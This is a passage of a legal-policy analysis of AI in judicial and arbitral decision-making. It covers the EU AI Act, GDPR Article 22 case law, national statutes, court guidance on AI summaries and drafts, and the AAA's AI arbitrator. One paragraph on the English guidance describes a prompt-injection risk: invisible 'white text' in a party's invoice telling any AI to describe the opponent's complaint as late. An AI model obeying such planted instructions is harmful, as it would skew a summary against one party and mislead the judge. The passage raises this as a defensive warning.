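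A tool that identifies unanswered questions can be exempt if it is used late enough in the process. In the Commission's example, the judge has already drafted the decision, and the software compares the draft with the file and points out factual questions that the draft does not address. The Commission treats this as improving a completed human activity. The tool must not assess credibility, determine what happened, suggest an answer or otherwise materially influence the findings. It could point out that the draft does not mention what was on the shelves, for example, but not that the photographs show that paint caused the damage.

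The timing matters because the judge has formed a view before the software contributes. If the software gave her the same list of questions before she started writing, there would be no completed activity to improve, and the provider would have to argue that the task was narrow or preparatory. That argument might succeed for a plain checklist, but it is harder to make for questions the software derives from the disputed facts.

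The exemption does not fit the rest of the draft perfectly. Elsewhere the Commission says that an improvement should not change anyone's legal or economic position. Yet a good question about the shelves might lead the judge to change 2,000 euros to 1,400, and a tool whose questions never did so would be of little use. The best answer is probably that the judge makes the change herself after looking at the evidence. A tool could still steer her without suggesting answers, for instance by raising only the questions that help the shopkeeper, so a provider that relies on this exemption ought to test for that.

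### Arbitrators and insolvency practitioners

Point 8(a) also covers alternative dispute resolution, which means resolving a dispute outside court with the help of an impartial body. The European Commission limits this to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. Arbitration normally qualifies because the award binds the parties, while a mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement normally does not. Proceedings also qualify if the outcome binds only one side, such as the trader in a consumer dispute. Point 8(a) does not cover AI used by the parties' own lawyers, because those lawyers do not act on behalf of the tribunal.

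Arbitral institutions have objected to how the draft would distribute the duties. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* describes a joint letter of 23 July 2026 from sixteen of them, including the International Chamber of Commerce's court of arbitration and the American Arbitration Association. They warned that the Commission risked regulating the wrong actors and making it unclear who is responsible for an AI-assisted award. The objection is reasonable because the institution usually administers the case while the arbitrators decide it, but it is less convincing when the institution supplies the drafting tool.

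The Act does not define "judicial authority", so the European Commission turns to the case law of the Court of Justice. A judicial authority is an independent body, established by law, with power to make binding decisions in the administration of justice. The Court has also considered whether a body is permanent, has compulsory jurisdiction, hears both sides and applies rules of law. Notaries generally do not qualify because they do not adjudicate between parties, and even a court does not qualify when its work is purely administrative. The Commission's chapter on justice does not mention insolvency practitioners.

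Under this test, an insolvency practitioner is usually not a judicial authority. A liquidator who accepts 1,400 euros of the joiner's claim applies law to facts, and the result may stand if nobody challenges it. But the liquidator is managing an estate, not hearing a dispute between two parties while independent of both. If the joiner objects, a court decides the claim.

A practitioner might still act on behalf of a judicial authority. The Commission gives the example of a court-appointed expert who prepares a report on the court's instructions and under its control. A practitioner whom an insolvency court orders to analyse disputed claims for its ruling is in a similar position. Court appointment alone should not be enough, because practitioners mostly exercise powers that insolvency law gives them directly. The Commission also says that someone who merely fulfils a legal obligation acts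 on their own behalf.

The same claims software could therefore fall under point 8(a) when the judge uses it to decide the joiner's challenge, but not when the liquidator uses it. This is an inference from a draft that does not address insolvency, and the result could differ where national law gives practitioners stronger powers to decide disputes.

### When a credit score is the decision

Annex III, point 5(b), covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to people refused credit. Article 22 gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions made with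 the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Unlike under the AI Act's classification rules, human involvement can determine whether Article 22 applies, because a decision with real human input is not solely automated. A bank could therefore try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee read a score calculated by an agency and press "refuse", then saying that a person decided.

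The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the details and argued that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

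The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read the word "decision" broadly, reasoning that otherwise the applicant could not get a proper explanation from either the agency or the lender. The lender would have made the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, would not have made a decision.

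The ruling sets no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank that follows the score in 98 per cent of cases is surely within the ruling unless it can show some independent assessment behind those decisions. A bank whose staff read payslips, speak to applicants and often depart from the score has a good argument that the ruling does not cover it. In cases between these two, a court would have to look at what the employees actually do, so the bank's records would be important evidence.

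The reasoning in SCHUFA also fits a judge who signs whatever the software recommends, since an earlier output can settle the matter before a person formally acts. But the ruling is about contracts, and Article 22 allows a statute to authorise automated decisions with safeguards. Data protection authorities also have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company could not invoke it.

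In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with 200 euros more in monthly income.

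Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court considered that this does not justify an automatic refusal to disclose. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two interests. Disclosure is often more useful to someone refused credit than a brief human review, because a wrong income figure or an old debt is much easier to contest once the person knows that it affected the decision.

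### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Confirming every low score without looking further would probably not count as meaningful involvement, so on this point British and EU law lead to similar results.

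EU law prohibits significant decisions made solely by automated means unless an exception applies. The UK now generally permits them, with tighter restrictions when they rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The organisation must tell the person affected about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A human therefore often becomes involved only after an application has been refused, and only if the applicant asks.

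The Act does not define "meaningful" but lets a minister do so by regulations, which could list situations that do or do not count. A list would give lenders certainty, but they might also use it to work out the least they have to do. If reading a score and an application form for one minute counted as meaningful, many lenders would do no more than that.

### Italy, France and Virginia

Italy comes closest to reserving the whole judicial decision. When courts use AI, Article 15 of Law 132/2025 leaves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. ("Magistrate" in Italian law includes both judges and prosecutors.) The article covers nearly every part of the joiner's case. A program could not lawfully decide when the seven days began, even if a judge later set the amount.

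Unlike recital 61, Article 15 is binding, and it protects the steps that lead to a judgment as well as the judgment itself. It does not specify how a judge must examine a draft or what happens to a judgment if she relied on one too heavily. An appeal court would have to settle these questions under ordinary procedural law, probably without knowing how she used the software. Article 15 also does not mention arbitrators or insolvency practitioners. Insolvency practitioners may come under Article 13 of the same law, which limits AI in the intellectual professions to supporting tasks and requires human work to predominate.

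The French rule is older and in one respect stricter. Article 47 of the Data Protection Act of 1978 provides that no court decision involving an assessment of a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. The article does not include the word "solely", so a French judge could not justify a sentence by a personality-based risk score, even as one ground among several. But the rule would not cover software that interprets the clause in the joiner's dispute, which is about a deadline and two shelves, because that software does not evaluate anyone's personality.

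For other decisions, Article 47 has a general rule much like Article 22 of the GDPR, which bars decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing of personal data. A separate French law of 2016, as amended in 2019, bars online mediation and arbitration services from relying solely on an algorithm. If a service uses one, the parties must receive clear notice and expressly agree. Two French companies therefore could not buy an arbitration service that runs on an algorithm alone, even if both wanted to, at least if it processes personal data. Vos, however, sees no objection in principle to commercial parties choosing a machine to decide their dispute.

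Virginia's 2025 statute covers only criminal justice decisions, from pretrial detention and prosecution through sentencing to parole. It requires the judicial officer or other responsible person to make these decisions, and prohibits making any of them without the involvement of a human decision-maker. It does not cover debt claims, credit refusals or liquidators' decisions.

The statute still allows risk scores and AI recommendations, and a defendant can challenge them in any way the law already permits. "Involvement" is weaker than the UK's "meaningful human involvement", though the responsible official's duty to make the decision strengthens it somewhat. A magistrate who followed the score in every bail case could still claim to have made each decision, so a defendant would probably do better to challenge the score than to try to prove that the magistrate had not really decided.

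## What courts tell judges about using AI

Statutes mostly don't specify what a judge may do with an AI-generated summary or draft. Judiciaries have begun to fill that gap with their own rules, usually issued as guidance. All of these rules leave the decision to the judge, but they differ on whether AI may write part of her reasons or show her possible outcomes, and on whether she must tell the parties that she used it.

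### England and Wales: review, verify and approve

The senior judiciary of England and Wales published a position statement on AI in October 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), it sets out five core principles. The first is that any use of AI must be consistent with the judiciary's duty to protect the integrity of justice and uphold the rule of law. This is uncontroversial, but too general to help a judge decide whether she may ask AI for a draft.

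Legal Cheek reports that the statement also bars AI tools from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. New products and pilots are overseen only through a central steering group that includes Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, so a court should not start testing a drafting program on its own initiative.

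"Every output" covers much more than draft judgments. If the software produces a chronology of the joiner's dispute, the judge has to read it, check each date against the contract, the invoice and the message, and accept responsibility for the result. That takes a few minutes with four documents and could take days with four thousand pages. The more detailed Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) confirms that judges must always read the underlying documents. A judge can use a summary to find her way around a file or remember what was in it, but not as a substitute for reading the file.

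The guidance does not recommend using AI for legal analysis because "current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment covers public products as of October 2025 and may not hold for newer models. English judges also have tools beyond public chatbots. In *Courts*, a written answer to Parliament, justice minister Sackman (2025) confirmed that judges have a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, and Rozenberg, in *Judging AI*, mentions a separate secure system that the courts service developed. The position statement's rule against displacing judicial reasoning is more durable because it does not depend on the software's quality.

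The guidance also discourages judges from using AI for legal research, except to remind them of material they would recognise as correct. Birss had already used ChatGPT in roughly this way in 2023, when he became the first British judge known to have written part of a judgment with an AI tool. He said he already knew the answer, could tell whether the text was acceptable, and took full personal responsibility for it. Birss now leads on AI policy, and several other judiciaries would not allow what he did.

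The guidance also warns that a party can hide instructions in a document as "white text", which software can read but people cannot see, and this is another reason to read the originals. Unlike an ordinary mistake, which might help either side, such an instruction would always help the party who planted it. Suppose the joiner's invoice contained an invisible line telling any AI system to describe the shopkeeper's complaint as late. The judge would not see the line, but if she had read the contract and the message, she would notice that the summary treated a disputed point as settled in the joiner's favour.

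Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a parliamentary committee that AI would be "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). The comparison works for transcription and email, but it is less helpful for a summary of a disputed file, which involves both routine work and judgment.

### Quebec: no part of the reasons

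In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec court decision cited case law that did not exist, which raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI. Global News reports that the episode made work on rules for judges more urgent. A judge could also copy false citations from a party's submissions, and forbidding judges to use AI would not prevent that. Looking up every citation would catch the error in either case.

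Québec's four chief judges signed common guidelines on 31 August and published them on 4 September. The guidelines cover the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts. Under them, judges should not use generative AI for substantive legal reasoning, for analysing facts, or for assessing evidence and credibility (Vernier 2026, *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »*). They also should not use it to determine the outcome or to write any of the analysis or orders in a decision. This last restriction would cover Birss's paragraph, even though he knew the law and checked the text.

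Judges should also not ask AI for outside information that might influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. In the joiner's case, the judge might ask a chatbot how many tins of paint that type of shelf can carry. Even if the answer were correct, the joiner and the shopkeeper would not know she had relied on it and could not dispute it.

The guidelines still allow AI to do some descriptive, organisational and linguistic work, such as writing a purely descriptive summary of testimony. They allow it to help with descriptive selection (reporting who said what and in what order) but not with normative selection (deciding what is relevant or credible).

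This rule would exclude the phrase "two days after the deadline" from the chronology, but it is harder to apply to the choice of entries. If the joiner and the shopkeeper exchanged thirty messages and the chronology mentions six, the software has in effect judged the other twenty-four less relevant. The guidelines partly avoid this problem by allowing chronologies only from facts someone has already identified, so the judge can choose the six messages herself and have the software put them in order. To see what a summary omits, she would have to go back to the source, which the guidelines require.

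Quebec's caution is partly about confidentiality. The Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* gives the lack of an approved, secure AI tool in Quebec's courts as a particular reason for the guidelines. Judges who use a public tool must not enter draft judgments or notes on a case. If the courts acquired a system like the English one, they could relax this rule and let judges use it to correct the grammar of a draft. The rule against delegating decisions would stay, because it applies to any system, however sophisticated. In a press release published by the Cour supérieure du Québec (2026), the chief judges added that generative AI cannot do even part of the work of judging.

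On its website, the Cour du Québec describes the AI guidelines as recommendations, but it also states that no judge may delegate the decision in whole or in part. A judge who let AI draft her reasons would clearly depart from the guidelines, but her judgment would probably stand unless she had also broken a rule of procedure or judicial ethics.

### Two answers for the same Canadian judge

On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its own guidelines. As Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, explains, they sort the uses of AI into three categories:

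- **Permitted:** administrative and drafting help, chronologies of undisputed facts, summaries that the judge then verifies, and improvements to the form of a text she wrote.
- **Limited:** finding inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying ranges of sentences or damages, and translating preliminary reasons. All of these require independent verification.
- **Prohibited:** deciding questions of law or fact, assessing credibility, exercising discretion, deciding guilt or sentence, and putting court documents into tools outside the court's control.

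Judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal are subject to both the Council's guidelines and the provincial ones. If such a judge wants to use software to look for contradictions between two witnesses' testimony, the Council's guidelines allow it as long as she verifies the result independently. The Quebec guidelines advise against it because searching testimony for contradictions is part of assessing evidence. She can comply with both by following the Quebec guidelines, but a judge in Ontario who hears a similar case can use the software.

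The Council's rule on ranges comes closest to allowing an option set. A court system might report, for example, that judges have deducted between 300 and 700 euros for comparable shelves. The range leaves the judge more room than a single figure, and she can check it against the earlier cases. But it doesn't include the grounds for a low or high amount, and it can still anchor her. If she thinks the complaint came too late, the correct deduction is zero, which is outside the range.

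### The Philippines, India, Australia and China

The Philippine Supreme Court supervises the country's lower courts, so its AI framework, adopted on 18 February 2026, has more force than most guidance. Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026) reports that nobody may use an AI tool until the full court has approved it, starting with a pilot. Court personnel must disclose which tool they used, for what purpose and with how much human oversight. AI output may not be the "sole, primary or determinative basis" of a decision. This is much stricter than ruling it out only as the sole basis, because a judge can nearly always point to something else she considered.

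India's Gujarat High Court prohibits AI for sentencing and drafting orders, but permits it for administration, research and "support in drafting". According to Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*, the risk of a permitted use varies with the tool and the case, and even language polishing can change the substance of a text. For example, if a judge writes that the shopkeeper's message "seems to have been in time", the software might shorten this to "was in time", which is a firmer finding than the judge made.

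According to a 2026 speech published by the Administrative Review Tribunal, Australia has no national rule on AI because each court and tribunal issues its own. In Victoria, the Supreme Court's 2024 guidelines for litigants state that the court does not currently use AI to make decisions or prepare reasons, because AI does not reason about the particular case. This describes the court's practice at the time and is not quite a prohibition. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* records mixed views on whether judges need guidelines, though the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal was already preparing some.

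China's Supreme People's Court goes furthest in encouraging the use of AI. Its December 2022 opinion supports tools that recommend similar cases, help produce legal documents and flag judgments that depart from the usual pattern. But it prohibits AI from deciding in place of a judge, however advanced the technology, and treats AI output as reference material only. Users may decline the assistance or stop using it at any time, though this freedom may be limited in practice for a judge whose court monitors departures from the usual pattern.

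In the table, "probably" means the answer is inferred from a text's general rule, and "unclear" means the text's published terms do not settle it.

| Judiciary | May AI summarise? | May it suggest options? | May it draft reasons? | Must the judge disclose its use? | Who answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes, but the judge must read the documents | Unclear; it may not determine the outcome | Unclear; it may not displace her reasoning | No general duty | The judge |
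| Quebec | Descriptive summaries only | No | No | Unclear; she considers a hypothetical disclosure | The judge |
| Canadian Judicial Council | Yes, with verification | Ranges, with independent verification | Help with form only | Generally no | Probably the judge |
| Philippines | Probably, with an approved tool | Probably, within the limit on its weight | Unclear | Yes: tool, purpose and oversight | Users for outputs, judges for rulings |
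| Gujarat | Probably | Probably not | No, apart from drafting support | Unclear | Probably the judge |
| Victoria's Supreme Court | Unclear | Probably not | Not in current practice | Unclear | Probably the judge |
| China | Probably | Yes, for reference | Yes, as assistance | Unclear | The judge |

International bodies have mostly worked at a more general level. In December 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines with 15 principles as a framework for courts writing their own rules. HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases* cites a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44 per cent of judicial staff had used AI tools but only 9 per cent had received any training or information about them. Training may have improved since then, but a duty to verify is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which errors to look for. The Council of Europe's advisory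 body of judges, the CCJE, is working on an opinion on AI in judicial decision-making, and its *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) gathers national answers for that opinion.

Holding the judge responsible for errors is clearly right for a single case, but it does little to reveal an error that a shared tool repeats across many cases. The English steering group provides a way to raise concerns about a tool, and the Philippine framework creates a permanent committee to guide the use of AI tools. How well either body works will depend on whether judges report the errors they caught in time.

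### What the formulas exclude in practice

Suppose the judge reads the joiner's whole file and then asks a secure AI tool for the most likely outcome. It suggests 1,400 euros, because the fitting was poor and the message was in time. She considers this for an hour, agrees, and writes the judgment herself.

In Quebec, the judge has gone against the guidelines by asking the question, because they prohibit any use whose purpose or effect is to determine the outcome. Her hour of thought doesn't change that. The Canadian Judicial Council would probably also object, since she asked the tool to resolve a question of law, not just to find a range. Under the Chinese opinion, she has done nothing wrong, because she treated the suggestion as reference material.

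The case is harder to classify in England and Wales. The judge read the documents, examined the suggestion and made the decision, so she can say that the tool did not determine the outcome. A critic could reply that she had no view until the tool supplied one. In the Philippines, the suggestion would not count as her sole basis for the decision, but it might count as the determinative one, and she would have to disclose it.

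Rules that limit AI's influence on a decision, such as the Philippine one, address the real danger but are hard to apply. Someone has to know what the judge would have decided without the software, and often she could not say herself. Rules that limit the tasks AI may be used for, such as Quebec's, are easier to apply because a record of the judge's prompts would show what she asked. But they also exclude some uses that might make her more careful. For example, she could not ask for the strongest argument against her reading of the seven-day clause, even after she had formed a view.

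Sundaresh Menon, the Chief Justice of Singapore, proposed a sliding scale for using AI in a speech on 9 October 2026. The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) reports that he considers the case for AI strongest when it acquires information, weaker when it analyses material or proposes outcomes, and weakest when it formulates judicial reasons. On this view, a judge might look at the outcomes AI proposes but should write the reasons herself. But a useful proposal comes with grounds, which she can easily turn into reasons. Menon also warned that a poorly designed workflow or a user's habits can make an acceptable use unsafe.

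A simple ban on delegation leaves more unresolved than either approach. The first edition of the Canadian guidelines, which Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making* summarises, prohibited judges from delegating decisions to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program. Yet clerks write drafts in many courts, and few people call this delegation if the judge examines the draft properly. A court that wants to exclude AI drafts therefore has to do so expressly, as Quebec did. Probably the best reason to treat AI drafts differently from clerks' drafts is that a judge can question her clerk about a draft and trust the answer more than a model's explanation.

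### Disclosure by judges

In the tax case *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tribunal disclosed in his decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through the judges' secure system, to summarise the material. He was deciding an application for disclosure of documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and not used AI for legal research. He considered the case suitable because he was deciding it on paper, without hearing witnesses or judging anyone's honesty.

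The statement describes the tool, its purpose and the human oversight, which is everything the Philippine framework asks for. It did not let the parties check the summaries themselves, but they had written the submissions he summarised, so they could compare his account of their arguments with the originals. The losing party would know to look for an omitted argument and would have little reason to suspect an invented precedent.

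English guidance does not generally require judges to describe their research or preparatory work. The Canadian Judicial Council likewise considers that judges usually need not disclose their individual use of AI, though courts should be open about the systems they deploy. Quebec's guidelines include an eight-step self-assessment. In the last step, judges consider whether their planned use of AI would damage public confidence if it were disclosed. The judge who wants to use the tool makes this assessment, and the public may never hear of it.

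Judges have reasons for keeping preparatory work private. They do not usually reveal which paragraphs a clerk wrote, and a note that AI corrected the spelling could invite a pointless appeal. A judge who voluntarily discloses using AI may attract more suspicion than a colleague who uses the same tool without saying so, which discourages disclosure. Requiring all judges to disclose would remove that disadvantage, but if the duty covered every spelling check, the parties would soon stop reading the notices.

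Some courts nevertheless expect more openness from the parties. Mondaq's *Using AI In The Courtroom And Emerging Issues* explains that Canada's Federal Court requires anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content to declare it, in the first paragraph if the document is a submission. In September 2025, the court promised not to use generative AI to decide cases or write judgments without first consulting the public. The promise covers the most serious uses, but a party cannot learn from it whether AI helped with research or document processing in a particular case.

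A reasonable rule would require the judge to mention AI output only if it concerned something the parties dispute. She would not have to mention a tool that put the invoices in date order, but she would have to mention one that summarised the evidence about the shelves or suggested a reading of the seven-day clause, because the losing side might have been able to rebut it.

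## How human checkpoints work

A human checkpoint stops the process until a named person has examined the AI output and accepted, changed or rejected it. Its effectiveness depends largely on how much that person has to examine at once. A judge may tell the parties that software summarised the evidence, but they still won't know how carefully she checked the summary.

An American service for construction arbitration gives the arbitrator a complete draft award to review. A tool designed with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County instead has a person verify one legal requirement at a time. The arbitration service accepts real cases but has published almost nothing about how its reviewers perform. Researchers have tested the court tool in detail, but so far only with law students.

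### From consent to signature

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers private disputes, opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The service takes two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. According to *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, the association developed the AI arbitrator with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

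Both sides have to opt in, and if either declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. By opting in, they consent under rule R-2(c) of the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator Rules* to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises.

The joiner's dispute would qualify only if photographs and papers could settle why the shelves sagged, because the service does not take cases that turn on whom to believe. Suppose the joiner and the shopkeeper accept that limit and opt in. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service's web page, describes what happens next:

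1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries.
2. The AI summarises the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues. The parties can comment, and the arbitrator sees their comments.
3. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator edits. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
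4. The AI drafts an award, with citations to the record.
5. The arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed, signs it and issues it.

The American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), calls the parties the first level of human oversight. If a summary wrongly states that the shopkeeper complained "two days after the deadline", he has as strong a motive as anyone to notice, and he can object before the arbitrator reads it.

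But the parties never see the analyses of the key issues or the draft award. If the software counts the seven days from the end of the work, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake. Arbitrators don't normally show the parties their drafts either, but they have usually worked out the reasoning themselves.

An earlier description, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* of October 2025, goes straight from the parties' check to a draft award and does not mention the arbitrator's work on the issues. If that work is a new step, and not just one the earlier description left out, it is an improvement, because the arbitrator can correct a misreading of the clause before the software writes several pages of reasons based on it.

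### The association's own figures

The only published figures on savings come from the association itself, which claims that the service resolves disputes 20 to 25 per cent faster and cuts costs by at least 35 per cent. The association gave the same figures three weeks before the service opened and attributed them to "early testing". It now attributes them to "early results" on its current page, but doesn't say how many cases they are based on.

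Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports another estimate from the association, a reduction from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, the saving is 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the advertised figure. The two estimates may measure different things, but the association explains neither.

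The most useful measure of the checkpoint would be how often arbitrators change the draft, and by how much. The association's page gives neither this rate nor a count of completed cases. The law firm Travers Smith has suggested that parties would want to know whether the human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. At present, parties have to rely on the assurance that an experienced arbitrator validates every output.

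It is also unclear whether the service has expanded beyond construction disputes as planned. The 2026 version of the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* covers all two-party disputes on the association's online platform. In April the law firm Dechert expected the service to reach other kinds of dispute later in the year, and a headline on the association's home page refers to its "expansion into commercial disputes". But Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026), published on 10 November, still describes the tool as limited to documents-only construction cases.

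The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which shows one party, before it files a claim, how an arbitrator might see the case. The simulator runs on the same system as the AI arbitrator, so a building company with many disputes could learn which arguments the system responds to and write its later submissions accordingly. The joiner, who sues once in ten years, would have no such practice. An arbitrator offers some protection against this if she reads the submissions herself, but very little if she works mainly from the AI's analysis.

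### Reviewing a finished award

A finished draft gives a single answer and the reasons for it. Suppose the draft awards the joiner 1,400 euros because the seven days in the clause run from the day the defect appeared. The arbitrator follows the citations, and they lead to the right message and photographs. But the award depends on an interpretation of the clause, which she can't confirm by looking it up in the record.

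The draft also changes the arbitrator's task. Instead of working out from the file who should win, she looks for something wrong with the draft. In a clear case, she would reach the same award either way. In a close case, she might find nothing wrong with a draft award of either 1,400 or 2,000 euros, so the software's choice of figure would decide the outcome even if she read every page.

This could get worse if arbitrators anchor on the draft's figure. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) also warns that arbitrators may rely too much on the AI's analysis. No published study measures either effect in this service.

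As safeguards, the association gives its arbitrators special training in reviewing AI analyses and has them work on the key issues before the software drafts anything. If the arbitrator decides at that stage that the seven days run from the end of the work, the draft should follow her reading. The best time for her to form a view is after she has seen the list of issues and before she opens the AI's analysis of them. Requiring her to note a provisional answer at that point would take a few minutes in a case like the joiner's. The association could also give her a set of options instead of one draft.

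### Challenges to awards written with AI

A losing party who suspects that the arbitrator merely signed an AI-drafted award has few ways to challenge it. US federal law lets a court set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias, but the court generally cannot review her reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a single invented citation would be enough to have an award set aside.

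Most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention. According to Akin Gump, the losing party could object under the treaty that an award was not "made by arbitrators", or that it conflicts with the public policy of the country where the winner wants to collect. The human arbitrator's signature helps answer the first objection. In Law360 (2025), the lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler expect challenges to focus on disclosure, fair procedure and whether the human exercised independent judgment.

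The first American case on whether an arbitrator's alleged reliance on AI is a reason to set aside an award, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, ended without an answer. John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from the Silicon Valley arbitration centre SVAMC, reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. In April 2025 LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing in part that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

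LaPaglia pointed to statements in the award about other games companies that were not in the record. He also said the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip, and he relied on ChatGPT's assessment that AI had probably written the award. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a legal blog, treats the claim as weak partly because of that last point. A chatbot's assessment of who wrote a text is poor evidence, but without a record of how the arbitrator worked, LaPaglia could hardly have produced anything better.

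On 9 December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. The petition raised no federal question, and the sum at stake did not reach the $75,000 that would have allowed a federal court to hear a dispute between citizens of different states. The judge did not address the allegations about AI, according to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026). In June 2026 the dismissal was still the last development listed in Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), a running list of reports on the case.

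The same obstacle could affect the AI arbitrator. NCLC, a US consumer law organisation, explains that a federal court can usually review an award only if the request for review itself provides a basis for jurisdiction, whatever the arbitration was about. Since the service takes low-value disputes, many challenges to its awards would have to go to state courts.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitration award. A care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body. As in the joiner's case, the outcome depended on a contractual deadline. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day time limit. The provider and its association then discovered that the award relied on legal writing and case law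 that did not exist.

The judge could not correct the arbitrator's reading of the law, since in Quebec even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award normally stands. But he could check whether the arbitrator had followed the agreed procedure. Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026) reports that the judge concluded the arbitrator had unduly delegated his power to decide by failing to verify the legal reasoning AI had generated. The judge annulled the award on 22 April 2026. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

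Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* observes that this appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted with AI. The use of AI was not itself the fault. The law firm BLG (2026) emphasises that the invented references were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, so a false citation on a side issue might not have been enough to set the award aside.

The ruling is welcome, but it applies only where there is evidence of delegation. If the AI had supported the same reading of the deadline with real cases, and the arbitrator had accepted it with as little thought, the award would probably have stood. He would have delegated just as much of the decision, but the care provider could not have proved it.

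Professional guidance also opposes delegating decisions to AI. Under the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline, arbitrators may use AI but should not hand over their decision-making power, and they remain responsible for the award. The American Arbitration Association's March 2025 guidance requires arbitrators to keep complete control over the decision and to disclose AI use that materially affects their reasoning, according to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026). Complete control is hard to reconcile with a rule under which the AI makes a preliminary decision. The association adds to the confusion by stating on its web page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own".

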